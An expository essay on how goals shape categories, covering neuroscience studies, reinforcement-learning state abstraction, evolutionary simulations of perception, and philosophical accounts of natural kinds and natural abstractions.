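*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* reports results that agree with Bracci's. It compared brain activity with several possible arrangements of the same items. In one, the patterns keep every feature in both tasks. In another, they keep mainly the feature that matters to the current task, and each task has its own separate dimension. This second arrangement fitted well in parts of prefrontal and parietal cortex. It makes features that matter only to the other task less likely to interfere.

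None of these tasks required people to build a goal-derived category. The task in Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino's (2021) *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior* came much closer. Thirty people imagined that their cargo plane had crashed on a desert island, and rated how useful each of 120 everyday items would be for lighting a signal fire, and then for keeping a boat anchored overnight. The ratings for the two goals correlated at only .12. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor. The next day, participants lay in a scanner and imagined using each item for one goal or the other.

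In visual regions, the same item evoked similar patterns of activity under both goals. Patterns in the inferior temporal cortex, also part of the visual system, reflected what the items were made of, which matters for both burning and anchoring. In several prefrontal regions, items evoked similar patterns if they were about equally useful for the current goal. The researchers found no patterns that reflected the items' price or their usefulness for the other goal.

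The researchers then trained a program to tell useful items from less useful ones under one goal, and tested it under both goals. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Prefrontal region | Same goal | Other goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial (low in the middle) | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Orbitofrontal (above the eyes) | 52.4% | 51.1% |
| Dorsolateral (high on the side) | 54.3% | 50.0% |

The ventromedial region seems to represent "very useful" in the same way whatever the item is useful for, which would let someone compare a chair for burning with a safe for anchoring. But 52% accuracy is only two percentage points above chance, and the apparent difference between the regions was not statistically significant. The low accuracy partly reflects noise in fMRI, so it does not mean that usefulness has only a slight effect on the brain.

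Castegnetti and colleagues describe the prefrontal regions as remapping the items, which is true in the sense that a chair's prefrontal pattern depends on the goal. However, the pattern appears to represent a judgement about the chair more than the chair itself. The visual system could supply the same information about the chair's shape and material each time, with the goal determining which of these facts count towards its usefulness, as the readout view predicts. Visual information and judgement are not completely separate, though, because the researchers also found patterns related to usefulness in the fusiform gyrus and the hippocampus.

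*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* supports the idea that activity in brain regions associated with value depends on the goal. When people had to choose the worst item in a set, this activity tracked how much better the chosen item fitted that instruction than the alternatives did, not how rewarding the item was.

### Learning a new rule for the same things

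Someone switching between burning and anchoring already knows what wood and metal are like. A task may have a more lasting effect if it requires people to learn something. *Dynamic updating of hippocampal object representations reflects new conceptual knowledge* (Mack, Love and Preston, 2016) gives the example of a couple looking for a fashionable home who then find out they are having a baby. They have to learn which features suit a child and mentally reorganise the homes they have already seen.

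To study this kind of change, Mack and colleagues had 23 people learn about eight pictures of insects, which had thick or thin legs, thick or thin antennae, and one of two kinds of mouth. A new rule can change which insects belong together without changing the insects. For example, if the rule depends on legs, two insects with thick legs belong in the same group even if their antennae differ. If the rule then switches to antennae, those two insects belong in different groups. Of the 28 possible pairs, this switch would bring 8 together and separate 8 others.

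Mack and colleagues found that the activity patterns that the insects evoked in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, changed to reflect what people had learned. According to UT Austin, the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex together build knowledge that suits a goal, and new learning in both regions updates it when the goal changes.

This is evidence that a task reshapes patterns in a region that stores memories as well as in those involved in judging usefulness, which makes it relevant to the dispute over stored concepts. The new patterns could replace the old ones, or both could remain in memory and be used according to the current rule. Returning people to the first rule without warning could show which happens. If they sorted correctly at once and the earlier patterns came back, the information needed to restore those patterns must have stayed in memory. If they had to learn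 the rule again, the second task would have changed the stored knowledge.

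## When different goals require different distinctions

When Mack and colleagues switched the rule for grouping insects from legs to antennae, the old groups didn't help because the two features varied independently. If insects with thick legs had nearly always had thick antennae, the old groups would have worked almost as well. So whether two goals require different abstractions depends on which features occur together in the things being grouped, as well as on the goals.

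### Sufficiency for a goal

The simplest kind of abstraction is a partition, a division of items into groups so that each item belongs to exactly one. Someone using the partition knows which group an item is in and nothing else about it. A partition is sufficient for a goal if merging the items within each group never worsens a choice. Let u(x, a) be how well action a serves the goal when a person applies it to item x. The partition is sufficient if every group has some action a* for which

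u(x, a*) ≥ u(x, a) for every item x in the group and every action a

A dieter who will eat anything under 100 calories can judge each food separately and needs only two groups, foods under the limit and all others. A dieter who wants the lowest-calorie food on the table has to compare foods with each other, which requires finer groups.

A partition that is sufficient for a goal remains sufficient when its groups are split, so a partition that puts every item in its own group is sufficient for every goal. The interesting question is how much the groups can be merged while the partition remains sufficient for one goal, or for several at once.

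### Eight branches and three goals

Suppose a camper has found eight branches. A dry branch will burn, a straight one will make a walking stick, and a heavy one will hold down a tarpaulin.

| Branch | Dry | Straight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | – |
| C | yes | – | yes |
| D | yes | – | – |
| E | – | yes | yes |
| F | – | yes | – |
| G | – | – | yes |
| H | – | – | – |

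Sorting the branches for kindling takes only two groups, A to D and E to H. Sorting them for walking sticks also takes two, but now A, B, E and F form one group and C, D, G and H the other. Neither grouping gives any information about the other. Half of the dry branches are straight and so are half of the damp ones, so a camper who knows only which branches are dry can only guess which would make a walking stick.

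A camper who wants both kindling and a walking stick has to combine the two partitions, which gives four groups of two. Adding the third goal gives eight groups of one. Each further independent yes-or-no goal doubles the number of groups, so ten such goals would need 1,024. In a world like this, two people with different goals could each learn every distinction useful to them and share none, while a person with many goals could hardly simplify at all.

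Now suppose the branches come from two equally common kinds of tree. One usually drops dry, straight, heavy branches, and the other damp, crooked, light ones. Each property matches the tree's usual form 90% of the time, independently of the other two. All eight combinations still occur, but A and H now each make up 36.5% of branches, and the other six make up 4.5% each.

The table below shows how often a camper limited to two groups would judge each property correctly.

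| Properties | Two groups, formed by | Dry | Straight | Heavy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Dryness | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Independent | Having at least two of the three properties | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Linked to the tree | Dryness | 100% | 82% | 82% | 88% |
| Linked to the tree | Kind of tree | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Linked to the tree | Having at least two of the three properties | 91% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

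Dryness now predicts straightness correctly with probability .82, because both usually match the tree (.9 × .9) and occasionally neither does (.1 × .1). The camper can make this prediction without recognising the trees. Counting properties works slightly better, and is wrong about a property only when that property differs from the other two.

When properties are linked, one distinction serves three goals fairly well. It would also serve a fourth goal that the camper has not thought of yet, if the property that goal depends on also varies with the kind of tree. This is a good reason for people to learn categories such as birds, which are based on clusters of correlated features, before they know what they will use them for. Whether such clusters are natural kinds is a separate question.

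Choosing by the kind of tree still leads to a wrong choice one time in ten for each of the three goals, so a camper who only ever wants kindling should group branches by dryness instead. The correlation between properties makes a shared grouping useful to everyone, even though it isn't the best one for any single goal. It also makes people's separate groupings more similar: a camper who sorts by dryness and one who sorts by straightness will agree on 82% of branches, compared with 50% when the properties are independent.

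### Watanabe's theorem

Both versions of the example describe the branches by dryness, straightness and weight, and this choice of properties already makes some branches more alike than others. In 1969, Satosi Watanabe proved that without such a choice, there is no basis for preferring one grouping over another. This result is called the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

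The proof works by counting sets. Eight branches can form 2⁸ = 256 possible sets, including the empty set and the set of all eight. Any two branches are both inside 64 of these sets and both outside another 64, so they have the same membership status in 128. This is true of branches A and B, which differ only in weight, and of A and H, which differ in everything. If similarity means belonging to the same categories, and every possible category counts equally, all pairs are equally similar.

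Most of the 256 sets are strange, such as the branches that are either dry or straight but not both. Nobody would give that category the same weight as "dry", but listing shared properties doesn't determine the weights. Murphy and Medin (1985) pointed out that plums and lawnmowers share endless properties, including weighing less than 10,000 kilograms and less than 10,001.

Goals are one source of weights. A camper who needs a fire, for example, has a reason to care about dryness. Weights may also come from people's senses, which may make some properties more noticeable, or from how well a property predicts others, as the kind of tree does. (Looking for correlations still requires a starting list of properties, which troubled Rosch in 1978.) So although Watanabe's theorem rules out grouping without bias, it leaves open how much of the bias comes from goals.

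### State abstraction in reinforcement learning

Computer scientists face the problem of sufficiency in reinforcement learning, where a program moves between the states of an environment by choosing actions and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. When there are too many states to learn about separately, it helps to merge some of them, which is called state abstraction.

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier methods together under five definitions. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of such an environment.) The same researchers summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The definitions run from the strictest to the most permissive:

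| Merge two states only if they have the same | Does planning with the merged states give the best plan? |
|---|---|
| Immediate rewards and next steps for every action | Yes |
| Value for every action, however the program behaves afterwards | Yes |
| Value for every action, if the program behaves optimally afterwards | Yes |
| Best action, and the same value for it | Yes |
| Best action | Not always |

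The last definition is the closest to sufficiency as defined above, but it still fails. Suppose a robot can go through a left or a right door, each leading to a room where the best action is to open a box. The left box is worth 10 points and the right box nothing, but the robot earns 1 point for using the right door. Merging the two rooms does no harm once the robot is inside, since it should open the box either way. But a robot planning its route with the merged rooms treats both doors as leading to the same place, worth perhaps 5 points on average. It therefore takes the right door for the extra point and ends up with 1 point instead of 10.

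The merged states are enough to carry out the best plan but not to find it. A learner may therefore need to distinguish between two states even when it should do the same thing in both at that point.

Walsh and colleagues use a small grid to show how much the definitions differ. Each state consists of a horizontal and a vertical position, a colour and a counter, and the program can change the colour or the counter in exchange for a penalty. If both have ten possible values, each position comes in 100 versions. The third definition removes the counter but keeps the colour, because the penalty for changing the colour depends on the current colour. This leaves ten versions of each position. The fourth definition removes the colour too, since the program never benefits from changing it. The fifth removes even the vertical position, and the program can no longer plan reliably. The task and the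 rewards are the same throughout, so a goal alone does not settle which distinctions to keep. The choice also depends on whether the program has to predict the results of actions it will never take.

They also consider which features a program should keep when its tasks are going to change. Their method is to solve a sample of tasks and keep every feature that mattered in at least one of them. This is the same as overlaying the partitions for kindling and walking sticks. If the sample is large enough and the program uses any of the first four definitions, it can plan as well in a new task as if it had kept every feature. If the sample is small or the new task is unusual, the program may have discarded a feature it needs. A camper who had only ever looked for kindling and walking sticks would have stopped noticing weight, which matters when it is windy.

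Keeping more distinctions leaves less data for each category, even when all the distinctions are relevant. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) describe how finer abstractions can represent an environment more accurately, but coarser ones are easier to estimate from limited data. A camper who has tried 24 branches has tried about three of each of the eight combinations. If the camper sorts the same branches into two groups, each group has about twelve, so the camper will know the two groups much better. Two learners with the same goal could sensibly use different abstractions just because one has had more experience.

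### Payoffs or truth

Hoffman and Singh argue in *Computational Evolutionary Perception* that natural selection, which acts on how well animals survive and reproduce, generally does not give them accurate perception. They disagree with the vision scientist David Marr, who believed that it had given humans a true description of what is in front of them. How much something benefits an animal depends on the thing itself, but also on the animal, its state and what it is about to do. Hoffman and Singh claim that perception tuned only to these benefits will routinely outcompete perception tuned to the truth.

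Hoffman calls his view the interface theory of perception, after the desktop on a computer screen. Two files that appear in the same folder may be stored far apart on the disk, and the desktop is useful partly because it hides this. On his view, even space and time may be part of the human interface, not of the world behind it.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, explain the argument with a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. Hoffman's group had tested the argument with simulations in which a resource came in eleven amounts, from 1 to 11, and each simulated animal saw every amount as either red or green. Let the amounts stand for levels of salt in a pool, and suppose the payoffs for laying eggs there are

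0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0

One frog sees pools at levels 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red, so its perception is tuned to payoffs. Green pools are worth 17.6 on average and red ones 4, so it should choose green. Another frog sees levels 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green. Its colours follow the real order of the levels, but its red pools are worth 9.2 on average and its green ones 11. If each frog chooses between two pools picked at random, the first will average 13.9 and the second 10.7, compared with 10.2 for choosing blindly.

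In simulations of this kind, animals with perception tuned to payoffs took over the population, and those whose perception preserved the real order almost died out. We would expect this from sufficiency when there is one goal and two colours. The payoffs at levels 2 and 10 are equal, so a frog that only accepts or rejects pools gains nothing by telling them apart.

### Adding more goals

Frogs do more than lay eggs. Berke and colleagues suppose that the frog also eats fly larvae, and that the best ones live in fresh water. To put numbers on this, let the payoff for feeding fall steadily from 20 at level 1 to 0 at level 11:

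| Average payoff from two random pools | Laying eggs | Feeding | Both equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green for levels 4 to 8 | 13.9 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Green for levels 6 to 11 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Choosing blindly | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

Perception tuned to egg-laying doesn't help a hungry frog choose a pool, because the pools it sees as red are, on average, exactly as good for feeding as the ones it sees as green. The two frogs do almost equally well overall, so adding one goal has nearly eliminated the advantage of ignoring the real order.

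Hoffman and Singh saw no principled reason why having more goals should make perception accurate, and left the question to detailed modelling. Berke and colleagues built such a model. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents, each with a randomly assigned colour for each of the eleven resource amounts. In each of 100 rounds, an agent had between two and eleven resources to choose from. It knew the current payoffs, worked out which colour was worth more on average, and picked a resource of that colour. Agents then left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the eleven colour assignments had a 0.001 chance of switching when copied to an offspring. An agent could change its choices when the goal changed, but not its colours. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions.

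Perception counted as veridical if each colour covered a single unbroken range of amounts. With one payoff function, the most common strategy at the end was veridical in 8% of simulations. This share rose to 12% with five functions, over half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. Only about 1% of all possible strategies are veridical, so chance would not produce this result.

Veridical perception can win with only two goals if they differ enough. The earlier numbers make it seem that an animal needs hundreds, but those payoff functions were drawn at random, and many were nearly alike. In a second set of simulations, the researchers gave agents only two payoff functions and varied how much these overlapped. Veridical perception won in about 10% of simulations when the functions were almost identical, in 91% when they overlapped by about half, and in all of them when they overlapped by about a tenth.

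Each generation lasts 100 rounds, so it can encounter at most 100 of the 2,000 payoff functions. The result for 2,000 functions therefore reflects the variety of tasks a lineage encounters over many generations more than the number of goals one animal has.

"Veridical" is a modest standard, too. A frog that saw level 1 as red and every other level as green would meet it while knowing very little about salt. But with 2,000 functions, 82% of agents divided the range almost evenly, with five amounts in one colour and six in the other. So the simulations support the claim that perception with many uses tends to respect the order of things in the world. They do not show that it captures much detail. They also do not show that the dimensions humans perceive are the ones the world really has, because the model assumes a real dimension and simulates only how agents divide it. The question of whether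 those dimensions are real is the part of Hoffman's theory that has attracted the most attention.

The payoffs also vary smoothly, so neighbouring amounts are worth similar sums for every goal. Like the two kinds of tree, this gives all the goals some structure in common, and unbroken ranges make use of it. Berke and colleagues accept that if payoffs varied erratically from one amount to the next, no strategy would have an advantage, but they argue that there would then be no point in perceiving the dimension at all.

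### Can perception change with the goal?

Hoffman could reply that an animal doesn't need one interface for all its goals. A pool might look different to a frog that is ready to lay eggs than to a hungry one. Berke and colleagues answer that human perception doesn't change with a person's goals in this way. Someone who has measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion and knows they are the same length still sees one as longer. A person who stops thinking of a stick as firewood and starts thinking of it as a weapon doesn't see it change.

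They make their argument conditional on perception being fixed, because researchers still disagree about whether goals can alter it. The brain recordings described earlier suggest that this assumption is reasonable for early vision but doubtful for later stages.

The argument may not need the assumption everywhere. If a frog could switch between the table's two ways of colouring pools, its senses would still have to supply the information for both. Overlaying the two colourings gives four groups (levels 1–3, 4–5, 6–8 and 9–11), each an unbroken range. The early stages of this frog's perception would be veridical by Berke and colleagues' standard, even if what it finally saw was not.

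A single goal can also require an animal to perceive the real order of the levels if it can do more than accept or reject a pool. Suppose a frog should swim towards the sea from a pool at level 2 and away from the sea at level 10. If it sees both levels as red, it knows that something is wrong but not which way to go. The two levels have equal payoffs but different best actions, so the frog needs to tell them apart.

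Gary Lupyan makes a broader version of this criticism in the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*. A plastic hamburger five feet tall and one ten feet tall are equally useless as food, but they needn't look the same, because they differ in other ways that might matter. Lupyan thinks that Hoffman and his colleagues confuse perceiving something with deciding what to do about it. He also imagines animals that care only about whether block towers will fall. By Hoffman's logic, all stable towers should look alike to them. People are good at seeing whether a tower will fall, but they can also count its blocks and see which way it will fall.

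That is a fair description of human vision, but not necessarily of other animals' vision. Marr himself thought a housefly probably has no conception of a surface. One computation makes the fly land when its view expands quickly, and a few others control how it follows things in flight. Berke and colleagues similarly allow that Hoffman's theory might fit an animal with few goals, such as a dung beetle.

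### How different are real goals, and how much room is there?

Some everyday goals are close to independent, as lighting a fire and anchoring a boat were in Castegnetti and colleagues' study. But the items in that study differed in many ways, including material and weight, while the frog's pools differ only in salt. More dimensions could weaken the result. Berke and colleagues expect it to hold as long as distinct tasks far outnumber the dimensions an animal can perceive. If an animal had more dimensions than tasks, it could devote each dimension to a single task and perceive only payoffs. Berke and colleagues did not simulate this argument, so it is unknown how many goals are enough for an animal that perceives many dimensions.

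Limited capacity matters even more. The agents had two colours for eleven amounts, so drawing one distinction meant giving up another. A frog with eleven colours could keep all the levels apart, which would serve any goal, so it would not have to choose between payoffs and truth. As goals multiply, a camper with unlimited room adds more distinctions, but an animal with only two groups has to find the division that is least bad across all its goals. Berke and colleagues report that the pattern they found does not depend on the exact number of colours.

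In their simulations, as in the earlier ones, every way of colouring the amounts took the same resources. They suspect that this favoured Hoffman's side, because a single threshold is probably easier for a nervous system to implement than several. Extra detail also takes resources, and Marr thought that the flexibility of human vision requires time and a larger brain. Including these demands could make perception coarser, but they give no reason by themselves to merge very fresh water with very salty water.

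### Categories in signalling games

In *Evolving Perceptual Categories* (2014), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor used signalling games to reach a position between Hoffman's and Marr's. In these games, a sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an action. The two can be parts of one animal, such as its senses and the system that controls its movements. If there are fewer signals than states, the sender has to use the same signal for several states, and those states form a category.

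O'Connor used games in which the payoff gradually falls as the receiver's action gets further from the ideal one for the state. One such game could have six states, each with its own ideal action, and two signals. If one signal covers states 1 to 3 and the other covers 4 to 6, the receiver's best responses are actions 2 and 5, which miss the ideal by an average of 0.67. If the signals separate odd states from even ones, the smallest possible average miss is 1.33. Selection should therefore favour categories made of neighbouring states.

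But states count as neighbours here when they require similar actions. If the states are temperatures, and an animal should burrow in both extreme cold and extreme heat, states 1 and 6 can share a signal with no loss. O'Connor concluded that animals should evolve to group together states in which similar actions have similar results. An animal's categories will follow real similarities if, and only if, similar things respond similarly to what it does. This fits both kinds of frog. The order of the levels matters to a frog that can swim towards the sea or away from it, but not to one that can only accept or reject a pool.

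### Goals and the objects of science

Danks (2015), in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, argues that even though scientists aim to find out what the world contains, the best theory of a subject depends partly on what they want from it. The best theories for two reasonable goals can have incompatible ontologies, meaning that they divide the world into different things. He supports this with simulated causal systems and with research on how to divide the ocean into regions for studying climate.

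One pair of goals he considers is predicting something from observations and predicting what will happen after an intervention. An invented example shows how these can come apart. Suppose that the temperature of one patch of ocean affects rainfall on a nearby coast. A second patch has no effect on the rain, but the same winds influence both. A forecaster will do better by using the two patches together, perhaps as a single region, because each contains information about the coming rain. For someone who wants to change the rainfall, that region is a poor unit, since warming the second patch would achieve nothing. (As Danks notes, nobody can yet intervene on ocean regions in this way.)

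In this example, a scientist could serve both goals by keeping the two patches separate, just as the camper can keep eight branches separate. The forecaster and the intervener disagree only about what to merge. Their conflict is therefore milder than "incompatible ontologies" suggests, but it remains, because a science that merged nothing would have no higher-level objects such as ocean regions.

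Danks also considers whether to combine all of science's goals into a single weighted score and accept whichever ontology scores highest. He knows of no concrete proposal for the weights, and expects them to vary with the context and the subject. In the branches example, the best grouping depends on the weights. When the properties follow the kind of tree and the three goals matter equally, counting properties is the best of the two-way groupings in the table, at 91%. Sorting by dryness scores higher once kindling makes up more than half of what the camper needs.

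## Which categories agents with different aims could share

One way to avoid weighing goals against one another is to look for categories useful for many of them, however much each one counts. Philosophers call a category a "natural kind" if it reflects a real division in the world, unlike an arbitrary one such as animals born on a Tuesday. If some categories are useful to almost anyone, they are good candidates for natural kinds, and we would expect learners with different objectives to share them.

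Philosophers disagree about how many such categories there are and what makes them special. We can compare their positions using five everyday examples: oaks, food, poison, weeds, and things worth saving from a fire.

### Categories as bottlenecks

The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall identifies natural kinds with categories that suit us and also suit inquirers whose aims and abilities differ from ours. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, compares these different aims to liquid flowing towards the neck of a bottle. In outline, her argument runs as follows:

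1. The categories that scientists use depend partly on what they want to predict and explain.
2. If natural kinds had nothing to do with us, it would be a coincidence that scientists' categories matched them.
3. So which kinds are natural depends partly on us.
4. It should not change, however, whenever our aims change a little.
5. Features cluster, and things of one type play many roles, so inquirers with different aims often need the same categories.
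6. Natural kinds are therefore best understood as the categories that work well for actual inquirers and for most agents fairly similar to them.

Examples of the first premise are easy to find. Ecologists divide organisms into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists divide the same organisms by descent. Franklin-Hall also cites Robin Hendry's suggestion that early chemists might have defined the elements partly by atomic weight if they had cared more about the speed of reactions.

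The second premise challenges realists, who hold that at least some facts about which kinds are natural do not depend on people. A realist might reply that scientists with the wrong priorities would make worse predictions and eventually correct themselves. Franklin-Hall answers with two imaginary scientists. One wants to explain every detail of every individual and so puts each thing in its own category. The other cares only about the coarsest patterns and uses far fewer categories than we do. Both can achieve their aims, so we cannot tell from their success whose priorities match the world.

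Realists have a better reply if they accept that there are many natural kinds. Khalidi (2023), in *Natural Kinds*, points out that people can classify according to their interests and still find real divisions, as long as they are interested in what the world contains. Ecologists and evolutionary biologists may then each have found some of the real kinds, and not by coincidence. This weakens the second premise, but the realist still needs a way to exclude arbitrary groups, such as elements whose English names begin with "b". Khalidi answers that members of a real kind generally share a cluster of properties. Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, accepts that human interests belong at the centre of an account of kinds, but argues that such an account fits conventionalism and not traditional realism.

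The fourth premise rules out the simpler view that natural kinds are whatever categories best suit our aims. Suppose people's only aim was to pick out a group of three ceiling fans and a particular geranium. On the simpler view, there would then be just two natural kinds: those four things and everything else. Franklin-Hall avoids this result by counting only epistemic aims, such as describing, predicting and explaining.

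The fifth premise has two parts. The first is that one grouping can help with several goals when properties go together, as they did in the branches from two kinds of tree. The second is that a single property can help explain many different things. All neurons tend to release neurotransmitters when exposed to certain neurotransmitters, though they differ in many other ways. This disposition helps explain many different abilities in animals from snails to seals, so researchers who study quite different behaviour will still need the category of neurons.

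Neither part holds everywhere. The wear on an animal's teeth can depend on where it lives, so it may resemble the wear on a neighbour from another species more than that on a distant member of its own. A scientist who cared only about tooth wear would have little use for classifying animals by species. Under the last step of the argument, species can still be natural kinds, because a natural kind has to work well for most inquirers but need not be the best category for each.

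### Who gets a vote?

The outcome of such a vote depends on who takes part. Franklin-Hall imagines a space in which agents with similar aims and abilities lie close together. An inquirer who shares all our aims but ignores wombats is close to us, while one who wants to know only how fast different animals move is further away. Her "neighboring agents" are those within a certain distance of us.

Whether a category is a natural kind can depend on how distant from us the agents we count are. Suppose a category works well for 18 of the 20 agents nearest to us and for 30 of the next 80. It is a natural kind if we count only the nearest 20, because it works for 90% of them, but not if we count all 100, because it then works for 48%, even though the things in the category are the same in both cases.

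Franklin-Hall accepts in a note that people fix both the shape of this space and the cut-off. Her choice to count only epistemic aims also excludes any agent who just wants to eat or keep warm. Human interests so come back into the account, and she openly presents it as a form of anti-realism. She wants natural kinds to be a useful legacy for future scientists, and she allows that someone who would rather steer those scientists towards certain questions might reasonably prefer another account.

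This makes natural kinds less independent of us, but it does not make them a matter of opinion. Once we have chosen a range of agents, the facts determine which categories work well for them, and we can get those facts wrong. Doctors once believed in a disease called hysteria because they thought that not having children caused distinctive symptoms in women. That belief about the symptoms was false, whichever agents we choose.

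We could also drop the cut-off and describe how wide a range of agents each category suits, which would make naturalness a matter of degree. Franklin-Hall doubts that even this ranking could be fully objective, because someone would have to decide what counts as a different point of view. A ranking would still be more informative than a yes or no, since it would distinguish a category shared only by human biologists from one that almost any inquirer would need.

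### Many real classifications

The philosopher John Dupré does not give widely shared categories this special status. In *Disorder* (2025), he restates a position he calls promiscuous realism, which holds that there are many ways of dividing things into kinds, and that these kinds often overlap and are all real. He holds that classification is always relative to a purpose. To a carpenter, for example, cedar is wood that resists rot and, in some cases, repels moths, but botanists place the trees that supply it in different groups. European cedar generally comes from the genus *Cedrus*, while the eastern red cedar of the United States is a juniper and the western red cedar is a cypress.

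According to Dupré, biologists have more than two dozen definitions of a species, variously based on evolutionary history, ecology, physiology and genetics, and no single one will suit every legitimate purpose. This is his reply to the possible objection that carpentry isn't science, and that science has the single aim of finding the truth. Wilson (1996), in *Promiscuous Realism*, argued that an "integrative" conception of species was a real alternative to Dupré's pluralism. In a reply published the same year, Dupré accepted that biologists might converge on a single conception but thought the evidence was against it.

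Dupré and Franklin-Hall agree on more than their labels suggest. Dupré thinks a general system that assigns each organism to one species is useful, since someone who has seen an orca eat a seal can then warn others about orcas. But he thinks this reason is practical and doesn't make species any more real than the carpenter's cedar. If he is right, two agents who know the same trees may group them differently without either being mistaken, and we should expect their groupings to match only to the extent that their purposes do.

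In *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*, Brigandt proposes that philosophers study each kind together with the aims that lead people to refer to it. Aims determine whether a kind matters in a given context and help settle where its boundary should go. He looks at the aims behind individual kinds because scientists in the same field may use different kinds for different purposes. Unlike Franklin-Hall, he includes practical, ethical and political aims.

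The Alabama sturgeon could be listed as critically endangered only because biologists recognised it as a species rather than as one population of a larger species. The aim of conservation therefore seems to favour narrow species boundaries. However, Brigandt points out that dividing populations too finely would produce more small, vulnerable species than anyone could protect, so even a single broad aim can give reasons for both narrower and wider boundaries.

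In earlier work, Khalidi objected that such aims can distract researchers from real causal patterns. The worry is reasonable here, because a reader may take "a distinct species" to be purely a discovery about fish when it also reflects a decision about what to protect. Stating the aim openly, as Brigandt advises, partly addresses this worry but does not settle which aims should count when people disagree.

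Brigandt also criticises Franklin-Hall for ignoring the aims that scientists actually have. He takes her to require that a natural kind support every possible aim, and wonders whether any category could. She actually requires only that it support the aims of most agents who are similar enough to us. But part of his criticism still applies, because a category that is very useful for one important purpose can be worth studying even if nobody with other aims would need it.

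### Summaries for any learner

The researcher John Wentworth proposed a broader claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of his work, describes it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions, which are compact summaries that keep the information relevant for prediction. The summary "oak", for example, would let a learner predict a tree's leaves, wood and acorns without storing every detail of every tree.

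Stated this way, the hypothesis does not mention goals, but "relevant for prediction" leaves open what a learner needs to predict. Suppose that two equally common mushroom species have the same value on 19 of 20 yes-or-no features and differ only in whether they kill people. A learner that treats them as one kind can still predict 97.5% of the features correctly. That category works very well for most purposes, but it doesn't tell someone looking for food which mushrooms are deadly. Similarly, *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows formally that an agent that chooses abstractions by a predictive score can prefer one that merges two states requiring different actions.

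The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for summaries that help to predict many things at once. It gives less reason to expect agreement about a distinction that matters for only one goal. *Abstractions are not Natural* objects more generally that when systems converge, they do so almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. People share senses and needs, for example, so their agreement about oaks does not show that a very different learner would have the same concept. Franklin-Hall's account has a similar limit, since her agents are all fairly similar to us.

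*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical treatment of two agents that each learn a model of the same environment. It examines when one agent's internal variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's, so that anyone who knows the second agent's variables can work out the first's. This translation could be guaranteed even if the agents wanted completely different things.

### Boundaries that depend on values

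In *Unnatural Categories* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of the person who draws it. Such categories would be hard to translate between agents with different aims.

Yudkowsky's main example is poison. Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom have few visible features in common, but there is a simple test for the category, which is whether a suitable dose kills a person. To show that even this test depends on what people value, he compares a poison that destroys one kidney with another that destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. Both destroy organs, but people call only the second one fatal, and he argues that this is because they care much more about brains than about kidneys.

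The comparison is less convincing than it first appears, because even an observer who did not care about human life would have reason to distinguish the two poisons. Losing most of the brain changes nearly everything a person does, while losing one kidney changes much less. Yudkowsky's case of partial brain damage is stronger. People can agree on every fact about the damage and still disagree about whether the person has died, and no further experiment would settle it. So values may fix the exact boundary of a category even when most of its members are easy to identify without them.

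*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* distinguishes caring about how well a model predicts certain things from caring about features of the model itself. A person's values can determine which facts are worth predicting, but they don't change those facts. For example, a hungry walker has a special interest in which mushrooms are deadly, but calling a deadly mushroom food doesn't make it any safer to eat.

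### The five categories compared

Yudkowsky discusses poison directly. The other entries in this table apply each view to cases that its supporters did not discuss in these terms.

| Category | Natural kind for Franklin-Hall? | Purposes that Dupré or Brigandt could cite | Likely natural abstraction? | Does its boundary depend on values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Probably | Botany, carpentry | Yes | Very little |
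| Food | Probably not | Cooking, nutrition | Only for learners that model eaters | Somewhat |
| Poison | Uncertain | Medicine, safety | Only for learners that model bodies | In borderline cases |
| Weed | No | Gardening, park work | Partly | Heavily |
| Worth saving from a fire | No | Deciding what to carry out | No | Almost entirely |

Oaks are the easiest example for the view that agents with different aims would share categories. Their features cluster, and someone studying birds, soil or timber could find the category useful. Its boundaries need not be perfectly sharp, since plants often hybridise, as Dupré notes.

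Food and poison are both relations between a substance and a body. An agent that examined salmon and bread without considering who eats them would have no reason to group them, but one that studied human digestion might. Many inquirers could need the general idea of food, because every animal has to eat something. "Food for humans" is narrower, and Franklin-Hall might call it a neutral kind, her term for a category that works well for actual inquirers or for some group of their neighbours, but not for both. Poison may be useful to a slightly wider range of inquirers if the substances that harm people also harm many other animals. Whether a substance counts as poison also depends on the dose, as one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, since even water can kill in large enough amounts.

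Fast growth and weak wood may well go together in weed trees, so a learner with no garden could discover part of the category. It could not discover the rest from trees alone, because local ecologists and other tree experts disagreed about the sugar maple. Brigandt's approach works well here, since the disagreement makes sense once each group has stated its aims.

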